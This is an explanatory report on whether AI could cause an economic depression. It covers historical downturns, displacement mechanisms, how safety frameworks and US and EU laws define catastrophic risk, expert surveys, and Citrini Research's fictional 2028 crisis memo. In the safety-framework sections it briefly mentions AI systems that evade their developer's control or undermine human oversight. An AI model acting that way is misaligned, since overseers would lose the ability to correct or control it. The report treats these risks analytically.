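# Economic collapse as a worst-case AI scenario: how seriously it is taken, and when it is expected

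## What would count as an economic collapse caused by AI?

An economic collapse caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical event in which AI pushes an economy into a depression or makes most people permanently poorer. This could happen without any AI system turning against its makers. People could lose wages because the systems do the work that firms bought them for, or share prices could fall and loans go bad because the systems earn less than investors hoped.

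Writers on the subject use "collapse" for anything from a bad year on the stock market to the end of paid work. In this report, it means a fall in output, jobs or incomes on the scale of the Great Depression of the 1930s, or a fall that never reverses. A smaller slump that ends is a recession, however severe. Many frightening events in American economic history do not meet this definition of collapse.

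### A ladder of severity

Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a given period, adjusted for inflation.

| | Fall in US output | Peak unemployment | Fall in share prices | Length of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recession (1948–2001) | 0.3% to 3.7% | 6.1% to 10.8% | varies widely | 6 to 16 months |
| 2008–09 | 4.3% | 10% | 57% | 18 months |
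| Great Depression | 29% | 25% | 89% | about 4 years |
| Permanent decline | no precedent | could stay low | could even rise | no end |

The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Ten downturns met that definition between the Second World War and 2001. Most were mild and short. Eight of the ten ended within a year, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The 2007-2009 Recession* (2010). Unemployment tends to lag behind output, though. It kept rising for more than a year after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, a pattern economists call a jobless recovery.

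The downturn that began in December 2007 was worse than any of these on most counts. *The Great Recession*, an essay by Rich for the Federal Reserve's history website, puts the fall in GDP at 4.3% and the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at 57%. House prices fell by about 30% on average. Unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%, a little below the peak of 1982, so the levels of severity overlap. This downturn stood out for how long its damage lasted. According to the think tank CBPP, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who had jobs fell by 4.9 percentage points in two years, and at the end of 2017 it was still 0.6 points below where it had started.

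Even so, the Great Depression was far worse. In *How Bad Was the Great Depression?*, a St. Louis Fed talk for economics teachers, the economist David Wheelock says that between 1929 and 1933 output fell 29%, unemployment rose from about 4% to 25%, consumer prices fell by a quarter, and some 7,000 banks failed, nearly a third of the total. Output didn't return to its 1929 level until 1939, and unemployment averaged 18.2% over the 1930s, according to The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics.

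That leaves a wide gap between 2008–09 and the Depression, and the pandemic recession of 2020 falls within it. Unemployment jumped from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April and GDP fell by more than 9%, according to MyEducator's textbook chapter *Recent Uses of Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy*. It was the deepest slump since the 1930s. It was also the shortest recession in American history, because the government and the central bank responded within weeks and a recovery had begun by May. An AI slump that reached the same depth would count as a collapse only if it then got much deeper or lasted much longer.

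Share prices are the least reliable measure. According to *Every U.S. Recession Since 1900*, a page on a private website, they fell by 34% in five weeks in 2020, but the recession lasted two months. *Stock Market Crash of 1929*, by Richardson, Komai and colleagues, reports that the Dow Jones index lost almost half its value by mid-November of that year, yet the effect on the wider economy faded within months, and by the autumn of 1930 a recovery looked close. Trouble in the banking system then turned a short recession into the Depression. The Dow fell to 89% below its peak and did not regain that peak until November 1954. A crash in AI shares would not by itself be an economic collapse, and the test would be whether it spread to the banks and to spending across the economy.

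Permanent decline is the hardest level of collapse to measure, partly because the United States has no modern example of it and partly because the usual indicators could fail to show it. If AI did most of the work and its owners kept most of the income, output and share prices could rise year after year while the majority grew poorer. The definition of collapse therefore has to include household incomes.

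### Spending, wages and who counts as unemployed

Aggregate demand is the total spending in an economy by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. One person's spending is another person's income, so when some people cut their spending, others have less to spend. Richardson and colleagues recount how this happened in the months after the 1929 crash. Frightened families put off buying things like cars. As demand dropped, Ford and other firms slowed production and sent workers home, and those workers then had less to spend.

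AI could reduce aggregate demand by lowering the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. The effect depends on the marginal propensity to consume, which is how much of an extra dollar of income a household spends. Rich households generally spend less of it than poor ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company replaces staff with software and $100 of income moves from wages to shareholders. If the workers would have spent $90 of it and the shareholders spend $40, household spending drops by $50. Aggregate demand then falls unless new investment by firms, government spending, exports, or extra purchases prompted by lower prices make up the difference.

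Past recessions did not usually start with a fall in consumer spending. The Congressional Research Service found that in all eleven post-war recessions up to 2009, investment fell by more than GDP and consumption by less. In five of them, consumption grew while the economy shrank. Its analysts took this as a reason to doubt the popular belief that falling consumption causes recessions. The finding should count against a scenario in which lost wages pull down the rest of the economy, but even a sceptic should not treat it as decisive. Households keep spending through a recession partly because they expect their incomes to recover. Someone who thinks their occupation has gone for good has less reason to run down savings or borrow.

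Displacement is the loss of paid work because AI does the task instead. It can be offset by reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, gives an example of each in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* (2026). Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept their job until the 1980s. The internet created the job of paid influencer, which few people would have predicted. Displacement does harm when it happens faster than reinstatement, so the speed of adoption matters as much as the number of jobs that AI could do in principle.

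Displaced workers do not always show up as unemployed, because some take worse jobs. Rajan describes office workers who compete for work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, pushing down pay for everyone already in those jobs. In the 1930s, one of Wheelock's grandfathers lost his job and counted towards the 25% unemployment rate. The other had managed a gas plant in West Virginia, and when it closed the company kept him on as a part-time night watchman, so he was still officially employed.

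Some workers who lose their jobs stop looking for new ones, and official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are actively seeking work. Those who give up instead lower the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who either work or look for work. In a town of 100 adults where 59 have jobs and 3 are looking, the unemployment rate is 3 out of 62, or 4.8%. If AI displaces six workers and all six search for new jobs, unemployment rises to 14.5%. If all six give up, unemployment rises only to 5.4%, and the loss shows up mainly in the participation rate, which falls from 62% to 56%.

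Unemployment can fall even while employers cut jobs. The United States provided a small example in November 2026, when employers cut 6,000 jobs and unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. RTTNews' *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Dips By 6,000 Jobs In November* (2026) attributes the fall in unemployment largely to a labour force that shrank by 178,000 people, and Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft baut Stellen ab* (2026) puts the participation rate at 61.8%, down from 61.9%. The economists cited in The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) point to retirements and the Trump administration's crackdown on immigration, which have cut the number of new jobs the country needs each month from above 150,000 in 2024 to between zero and 40,000. AI is therefore not the obvious cause. A single month is weak evidence in any case, since the government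 first reported 60,000 new jobs for September and later revised that to 3,000.

### Four routes to a collapse

In the collapse scenario that has most alarmed investors, AI works, and firms use it to replace office workers faster than new tasks appear. People who lose their pay spend less, and weak sales push other firms to automate and lay off staff in turn. This loop, called the displacement spiral, could damage the economy within a few years, but it requires AI good and cheap enough to take over a great deal of work.

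An AI investment bust starts instead when returns fall short of what investors paid for. AI share prices then drop sharply, and companies stop building. This too could happen fast, and the sums at stake are large. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the level of a year earlier.

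An attack or a malfunction could disable banks, payment systems or electricity in hours or days. AI would have to be good at breaking into systems to carry out such an attack, but nobody would need to be making money from AI. A malfunction could do this damage only if somebody had already put AI in charge of something important.

In the slow route, human labour gradually loses its value, probably over decades. This route requires AI to succeed more completely than the others do, in physical as well as office work, until employers have little reason to pay people for anything. Some researchers fear a broader process they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy and the state because neither depends on their work any longer.

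These routes can overlap. Rajan imagines an AI company that comes close to a monopoly before governments step in and cut its profits. He then asks how the industry would service its huge debts, and whether a financial crisis would follow. In that case, investors would lose their money even though the technology had succeeded. The distinction between success and disappointment still matters for interpreting news, because a much better AI model makes mass displacement more plausible and an investment bust somewhat less so. Two people can therefore both expect an AI-caused slump while disagreeing about nearly everything AI will be able to do.

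### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date so others can check it later. A scenario describes what could happen if certain assumptions held, and its author may find it worth writing about even if they think it unlikely. A stress test is an analysis of who would survive a harsh scenario.

The best-known stress test is the Federal Reserve's annual test of large American banks. In the severe case of the central bank's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, share prices fall by about 58%, house prices fall by 30%, and unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027. Output falls by 4.6%, according to the results that the Federal Reserve (2026) published later. This is close to what happened in 2008–09 and far milder than the Depression, so a bank that passes has not shown that it could withstand a collapse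 in the sense used here. The test also has a milder baseline, which resembles the average of private forecasts, but the Federal Reserve (2026) stated in its February 2026 announcement that the scenarios "are not forecasts".

Public debate about AI often treats scenarios as forecasts, especially when they come with dates and precise numbers. Rajan, for instance, calls the research firm Citrini's story of mass white-collar job losses by 2028 a "forecast". Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reports that the firm offered it as preparation for "left tail risks", meaning very bad but unlikely outcomes. Critics can dispute a scenario's assumptions or the steps between them, but saying that it probably won't happen is no objection, since its author may well agree.

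Reading a stress test as a prediction can even get the outlook backwards. The Federal Reserve generally makes its harsh scenario more severe when the economy is growing or asset prices have risen, because it does not want to tighten requirements on banks during a slump.

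## Does the AI safety field treat economic collapse as a catastrophic risk?

AI safety is the field of researchers, company teams and officials who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of them worry about mass unemployment, and the large surveys and catalogues of AI risk include it. But when companies and legislators defined catastrophic AI harms in their written rules, they chose weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, and nearly all of them left out economic collapse.

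The omission matters because developers have to look for listed harms before they release a model, and some have to report to a regulator, while nobody has to act on a harm that appears only in surveys.

### What the rules cover

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. For example, if a new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, it crosses a threshold and the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

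Governments have added their own lists. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks of this kind and report serious incidents. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic" risks, and companies can sign a code of practice that explains how.

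| Rules | Main harms they name | Would a depression count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that automates AI research | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | No |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI that automates AI research; AI that undermines human control | No |
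| California's SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI acting alone; AI that evades control | Only if one of these caused it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Only if one of these caused it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control; other risks a developer identifies | Arguably |

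OpenAI comes closest to counting economic losses. The April 2025 version of its framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". A depression would easily exceed that amount. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so even a repeat of 2008–09, when output fell by 4.3%, would cost about $1.3 trillion a year.

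But OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes four other tests. The risk has to be plausible, measurable and "net new", meaning that AI adds something to what was already possible, and the harm has to be "instantaneous or irremediable". It would be hard to show that a displacement spiral meets the last test. Layoffs would spread over months or years, so governments would have time to respond, even if they responded badly. A permanent loss of income for most people might count as irremediable, but nobody could be sure it was permanent until long after the models that caused it had gone on sale.

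The first step in measuring this risk is easier than it looks, because OpenAI already tests its models on real tasks from 44 occupations, using a benchmark called GDPval. Such a test can show that a model does an accountant's tasks well, but not whether firms will lay off accountants, how quickly, or whether new work will appear for those who lose their jobs.

One threshold is indirectly relevant to the economy. All three companies watch for AI that can do the work of AI researchers, because it might speed up AI progress faster than anyone could supervise. Such a model could presumably do much other office work too, so this threshold might give early warning of mass displacement. But the companies' responses, such as guarding the model against theft, would address other risks and would not help the people whose jobs it can do.

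Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation shows that a company can set a threshold for a social harm if it wants to. Manipulation works gradually, through many conversations, and is hard to measure. People usually object to a threshold for job loss on the same grounds, that the harm is gradual and hard to measure.

California's legislators defined catastrophic risk more narrowly than OpenAI defined severe harm. The definition in SB 53 covers only a "single incident" in which a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The model must also have done one of a few specific things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

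A displacement spiral meets no part of this definition. It would not be a single incident, because thousands of employers would be making separate decisions, probably with models from several companies. Lost salaries are not property damage. Replacing clerks with an AI model is not one of the listed acts either, and it is usually legal. The law would cover an AI-enabled attack on banks or payment systems if the AI acted largely alone, so one of the four routes to a collapse falls at least partly within the definition.

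The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was worded slightly more broadly than California's law. It covered $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property", which might include some purely financial losses. But the damage still had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a person did it. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law.

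Only the European definition could plausibly cover a depression. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one with "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because they could harm public health, safety or "the society as a whole". Unemployment of 25% would surely have such an impact. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a company could argue that a depression has too many other causes.

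The code of practice lists only four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a developer could add mass job loss to its own list, but it would have to decide to do so itself, against its commercial interest.

### What researchers count as catastrophic

Research on AI risk covers more risks than the rules do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that surveys the field, sorts risks by cause into misuse by people, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and systemic risks that arise from how society uses AI. Mass unemployment has its own entry among the systemic risks, next to the concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge. Grey and Segerie class all of these as accumulative, meaning that the damage builds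 up through many small changes without a single decisive event.

They also distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect something like 10% of the world's population and allow for eventual recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They give mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies as an example of a catastrophic risk.

A depression confined to the United States would fall short of this standard, because the country has only about 4% of the world's people. Adding the European Union would bring the share close to 10%. The 1930s suggest that a depression on that scale would spread to other countries, so the definition probably covers a collapse that starts in America. But Grey and Segerie's entry on unemployment goes further than their example. It warns that displaced workers might never find new roles, and that people who lose their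 economic leverage would lose political influence too. Such a loss would be closer to their existential category, and it overlaps with gradual disempowerment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also lists labour market effects among the systemic risks, but in a calmer tone. New national studies from Denmark and the United States had found no effect of AI on total employment, even though American workers were taking up general-purpose AI quickly. About 30% of them used it at the end of 2024, and 46% did by the middle of the next year.

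The experts were more worried about who gets the income. AI may move earnings from workers to the owners of capital, and rich countries are likely to benefit sooner than poor ones. They also describe how AI can lower pay in an occupation even as employment in it grows. When AI takes over the more expert tasks in a job, the job needs less skill, so more people can do it. An official who tracked only the number of jobs would miss the fall in pay.

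### Putting numbers on the worry

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to rank economic harm against other AI risks. It is based on a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks, each rating the severity of only those within their expertise. The experts estimated the chance of different levels of harm by late 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as they were, and then if those institutions made sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

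The five most severe risks if nothing changed were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. "Inequality and unemployment" was not among them, but experts still gave it an 11% chance of catastrophic harm after mitigation. Only four other risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, both at 12%.

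So the gap between unemployment and the classic safety concerns nearly closes once people try to reduce the risks. One panellist's explanation was that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". Experts may also know more about preventing a model's misuse than about protecting workers from its effects. Saeri and colleagues warn that some estimates may have fallen further partly because they started higher.

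The 11% refers to catastrophic harm, not specifically to economic collapse. A harm could count as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is low for a question about whole economies. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output and about 0.3% of a year's American output, which matches the fall in the mildest post-war recession. A depression that cut American output by 29% would cost nearly ninety times as much.

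The study also grouped inequality with unemployment, so a panellist could have been thinking of a much richer elite without a slump. The experts did not all use the same measure either, because each could have had deaths, money or politics in mind. The figure does show that specialists in AI risk put economic harm in the same range as the harms that already have thresholds.

Large companies have given it far less attention. *Unmitigated* (2026) compares the same experts' judgements with the risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge. The experts put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030, if nothing changed, at 46.9% for inequality and unemployment and 50.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Of the top 100 companies, 35% acknowledged the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, but only 3% acknowledged the risk from inequality and unemployment. More of them (41%) acknowledged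 discrimination, which the experts thought less likely to do severe harm.

The 46.9% calls for even more caution than the 11%, because losses of $100 million were enough to count as severe. The gap in attention is still striking. A plausible reason is that companies write about the risks that could cost them money. Discrimination brings lawsuits and a cyberattack stops the business, but the worker and the state bear most of the cost of a layoff. Employers may also be reluctant to describe their own staffing plans as a danger to society.

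AI researchers as a group are more concerned. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016 and published its latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, rated how much concern various outcomes deserved over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, between 69% and 72% thought that growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. About as many said the same about dangerous groups getting hold of tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% said it about a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

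In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, 71% had expressed the same degree of concern about inequality, so opinion has hardly moved. More people worried about inequality than about rogue AI in both rounds, but they may have considered inequality more certain rather than worse. The same researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10%. Inequality also differs from economic collapse, since it can grow in a booming economy and has grown in many countries without a depression.

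The survey's answers are also older than its publication date, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024. Only 10% of the people it invited replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The survey is a fair guide to what academic AI researchers thought two years ago, but a weaker guide to what the developers of the newest systems think now.

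This literature leaves a gap between growth and human extinction. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws on five earlier studies to plot five paths for world output per person up to 2050, labelled "Modest growth", "Widespread adoption", "Baseline AGI", "Intelligence explosion" and "Human extinction". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The world gets richer in the first four, and none of the five is labelled a depression. Five studies are a small sample, but a reader who knew only these could easily overlook the possibility of an economic collapse that humanity survives.

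### An open letter about the economy

In July 2026 some of the field's best-known figures signed an open letter warning that AI might become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. The letter, organised by Stanford University's digital economy lab, listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel Prize winners, had signed by the day of its release, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

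The letter has four sentences, and its signatories want leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. They did not propose a specific law or tax, or name a level of unemployment that should trigger action, which probably made it easier for company executives and their critics to sign the same text. Signing the letter also did not amount to predicting a depression, since large-scale displacement is a weaker claim.

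Bengio's signature is more relevant than most to what AI safety includes, because he is also one of the most prominent people warning about AI that escapes human control. In a separate statement, he said that letting market forces play out risked "leaving most citizens behind". A second open letter that month, *Pacing the Frontier*, was about the development of AI itself.

### Reasons to leave it off the list

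People who work to prevent extinction tend to see a depression as a lesser kind of disaster because, unlike extinction, it is something economies eventually recover from. This argument is sound for an AI investment bust and probably for a displacement spiral, but it fails for the slow route because nothing in that scenario brings wages back by itself.

A depression can cause losses that remain after output recovers. Mass unemployment in Germany helped bring the Nazi party to power in 1933, and the war the Nazi government started killed tens of millions of people. Whether a depression is recoverable depends partly on what voters and governments do during it.

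A second reason is scale. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a depression that kills 10 million people, and a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion. The expected number of deaths is 2 million from the depression and 8 million from extinction, although the depression is 200 times likelier. If the depression would kill 50 million, its expected deaths rise to 10 million and it becomes the larger concern. Many people in AI safety would also count the future generations who would never be born, which would make extinction the larger concern however many people the depression killed.

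It's hard to know which of those death tolls is realistic. Harvey Brenner, who studied unemployment and health, told a committee of the US Congress in 1979 that each percentage-point rise in unemployment raised mortality by about 2%. At that rate, the rise from 4% to 25% in the Great Depression should have increased deaths by roughly 40%, but US death rates mostly fell in the worst years of the Depression, although suicides rose. A modern collapse might be deadlier, but the case for including economic harm on the list is stronger if it rests on lost incomes and political upheaval rather than deaths.

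Responding to an economic collapse is the job of central banks, which can cut interest rates, and finance ministries, which can send people money. AI companies can do neither. Central banks and finance ministries responded quickly in 2020, which kept that year's slump short. It seems reasonable for safety researchers to work on problems that no such institutions are responsible for.

The institutions responsible for handling a depression may not be preparing for the future that AI researchers expect. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the huge spread in predictions about AI and growth largely to a disagreement over AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists don't. If the AI researchers are right, the people whose job is to handle a depression are the least likely to foresee one caused by AI. Leaving the problem to these institutions is therefore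 safe only if the economists are right, in which case there is much less to handle.

The best reason for leaving job loss out of safety frameworks is more practical. A company can train a model to refuse questions about making viruses and still sell it for everything else. But a model's ability to do an accountant's work is both what threatens accountants' jobs and what customers pay for, so no safeguard can remove one without the other. A company whose model reached a threshold for job loss could only hold it back or release it slowly, and its competitors might not do the same.

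This is a good objection to a threshold that blocks release, but a weak one to a duty to inform. Before releasing a model, developers could tell governments which occupations' tasks it can do and how customers are using the previous one. Labour ministries can't easily find that out themselves.

### Reasons to put it on

People who want economic harm counted as a catastrophic risk say it is more likely than the disasters already counted. Mass job loss requires only that AI works as its developers say it will and that firms keep trying to cut costs, whereas a pandemic from an AI-designed virus requires someone who wants to cause one, and a takeover requires an AI system that works against people. Job loss could also come sooner, since an AI system can be good and cheap enough to replace office staff long before it could overpower a government.

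This argument is persuasive about displacement but much less so about collapse. Some displacement is close to certain, as it is with any useful technology. Unemployment would reach 25% only if firms also adopted AI quickly, new tasks failed to appear, spending fell, and governments failed to make up the difference. A depression is therefore less likely than job losses. The fair comparison is between a depression and a pandemic, and it's far from obvious which is more likely.

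Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) make a related case from inside the field in *Position*, a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that AI safety researchers focus too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and existential threats, and that the greatest immediate risk may be AI disrupting people's agency and economic dignity at work. They say that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want and serves their interests, isn't beneficial if it ruins people's livelihoods.

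Hazra and colleagues describe a mechanism that could contribute to a depression. If AI makes future earnings harder to predict, they expect workers in jobs exposed to AI to save more as a precaution, which would cut spending before anyone had lost a job.

But most of their proposals deal with other problems. Besides support for displaced workers, they want royalties for people whose work trained the models, better detection of AI-generated content and wider participation in AI policy. These other measures might help writers and artists, and royalties might replace a little lost income, but they would do little to stop a fall in spending across an economy. A reader could accept their view that safety researchers neglect the subject of work and still think that other fields should study the risk of a depression.

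People focused on extinction should care about a depression mainly because it could make every other AI risk harder to manage. Suppose a dangerous AI system appears when a fifth of the workforce is unemployed. Tax revenue has fallen, ministries are overwhelmed, and voters have lost patience with experts. Funding for safety research, much of it from governments and wealthy donors, may have disappeared. The government is less able to inspect AI companies or negotiate with rivals abroad, and it may be tempted to relax its rules in the hope of growth.

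The Great Depression led to some of the strongest economic regulation the United States has ever had, including federal deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission. If AI caused a similar collapse, millions of unemployed voters might demand limits on it that a contented public would never support. A slump could also slow AI development, because companies build fewer data centres when sales fall and lenders are nervous.

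The strength of that reply depends on the cause of the slump. After an AI investment bust, money for new models would be scarce and safety researchers might gain time. In a displacement spiral, AI companies could be among the few businesses still growing, and governments short of revenue would have to regulate the companies whose taxes they most needed.

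## How could AI that works well cause a depression?

The displacement spiral became a Wall Street worry on 22 February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026). Better known by its online title, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", it is a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028 in which an analyst looks back on two years of layoffs, defaults and falling share prices. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, developed it from an idea by Alap Shah, an investor. In the story, AI works as well as its makers hoped, and its success causes the damage.

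The authors called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". Van Geelen later put its probability at 10% to 15%, according to a summary of the Odd Lots podcast interview *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). He presumably meant the probability of something like the scenario, since a story with this many parts can't come true exactly.

### From software to mortgages

The trouble starts at companies that sell yearly subscriptions to business software. By late 2025, coding agents (AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision) let one competent developer copy the main functions of such a product in weeks. Customers can then get lower prices just by threatening to build their own version. In one scene, a purchasing manager uses this threat to get 30% off a renewal, when the salesperson had expected to raise the price by 5%.

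The next example in the story is ServiceNow, a real company that charges by the number of users. When its customers cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow responds by cutting 15% of its own staff and spending the savings on AI. In Citrini Research's story, the most threatened firms adopt AI fastest because waiting is too risky, whereas in the past established firms have often resisted a new technology until it ruined them, as Kodak did.

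Van Geelen argues that firms would keep spending on AI in a slump, when they would normally cut investment, because replacing staff with AI lowers their total costs. In his example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by 14%, so it has even more reason to make the switch when sales are weak.

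Meanwhile, AI shopping agents compare every price and avoid the 2% to 3% fee on card payments. Delivery apps, travel sites, insurers and estate agents lose the income they made from customers who were too busy to look elsewhere, so they cut staff too.

In this scenario, the people who lose their jobs are those whose spending the economy most depends on. White-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary (non-essential) spending, according to Citrini Research. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and the arrival of workers like her lowers other drivers' pay. Colleagues who still have jobs save more in case they are next. Households draw on their savings, which hides the problem for two or three quarters, but the country is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

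Van Geelen estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%, which is more than his other figures can account for. If white-collar workers do 75% of this spending, 2% of them losing their jobs would cut it by only about 1.5%, even if they stopped all discretionary spending. The rest of the drop has to come from people who still have jobs but spend less out of fear, or from layoffs that mostly hit the highest paid. Both are plausible, but he gives no source for the 3% to 4% estimate.

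Next the losses reach private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds instead of banks. By Citrini Research's count, it grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion by 2026. A good part of it paid for buyouts of software companies, and the lenders assumed that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. One borrower was Zendesk, whose software helps firms handle customer complaints. In the story, AI agents resolve the complaints themselves, Zendesk breaks the terms of its $5 billion loan in September 2027, and lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar.

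The narrator admits that this should be survivable, because investors in these funds commit their money for seven to ten years and can't rush to withdraw it as bank depositors can. But some of the largest fund managers, including Apollo and KKR, had bought life insurance companies and invested policyholders' retirement savings in loans the managers had arranged. When the loans go bad, regulators make the insurers hold more capital against them. The insurers then have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market. They have also passed part of the risk to related companies in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, so nobody can tell who will bear the losses, and markets crash in November 2027.

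The direct losses look too small to do this. Fund managers in the story put software at 7% to 13% of their assets. If that range held across the whole $2.5 trillion, software loans would total at most $325 billion. If all of them fell to 58 cents on the dollar, lenders would lose about $137 billion, less than 0.5% of a year's American output. The crash therefore depends on panic about who holds the bad loans.

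Mortgages are a bigger danger because Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes. The borrowers at risk in the story have excellent credit records and made 20% down payments, but their lenders assumed they would keep earning roughly the same income for up to thirty years. In the 1930s, many homeowners with sound loans defaulted because they had lost their jobs. Van Geelen overlooks this precedent when he claims that no earlier American mortgage crisis had a comparable cause, but it makes his scenario more believable. By June 2028 in the story, house prices have fallen 11% in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle over a year, though missed payments are still well below 2008 levels.

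The government is then short of money when people most need help, because it raises most of its revenue by taxing pay. In the story, federal receipts run 12% below projections by early 2028. Congress is debating two bills that would send money to households, one partly funded by a tax on AI computing, but has passed neither. The central bank can cut interest rates and buy bad loans, but that doesn't give employers a reason to rehire the workers AI replaced.

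*Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought*, a reply on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that the loss of tax revenue probably wouldn't matter, because a government whose economy is booming can tax whatever is growing. Commenters objected that profits are harder to tax than wages because companies can move them abroad.

### How bad it gets

When the memo ends, unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak, and the labour share is 46%, down from 56% in 2024. The first two figures are about as severe as those of 2008–09 and much less severe than those of the Great Depression. The memo is the most famous story of an AI-caused economic collapse, but by the definition used here it describes a severe recession rather than a depression.

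The memo's scenario also requires less automation than many readers assumed. Unemployment was about 4.3% when the memo came out. For it to reach 10.2%, about one in eight white-collar workers would have to be out of work, if all the losses fell on them. More careers than that would be lost, because people like the product manager find worse jobs and don't count as unemployed. But the total would still be well short of the scenario described in Raghuram Rajan's Chicago Booth essay, in which AI "ends most white-collar employment by 2028".

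The labour share is the most alarming of the three numbers. By Citrini Research's figures, it took fifty years to fall from 64% to 56%, and in the scenario it falls another ten percentage points in four years. If output stayed the same, workers' total pay would drop by 18%. If that drop never reversed, it would count as a permanent decline, the last rung of the ladder.

Van Geelen leaves open whether the spiral reverses. His narrator fears that shares could fall 57%, as they did in 2008–09, if the mortgage market cracks. But the narrator also writes that "repricing is not the same as collapse" and thinks the economy can settle into a new balance. The case for a downturn worse than 2008–09 depends mainly on van Geelen's claim that the spiral has "no natural brake".

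### What the essay did to the market

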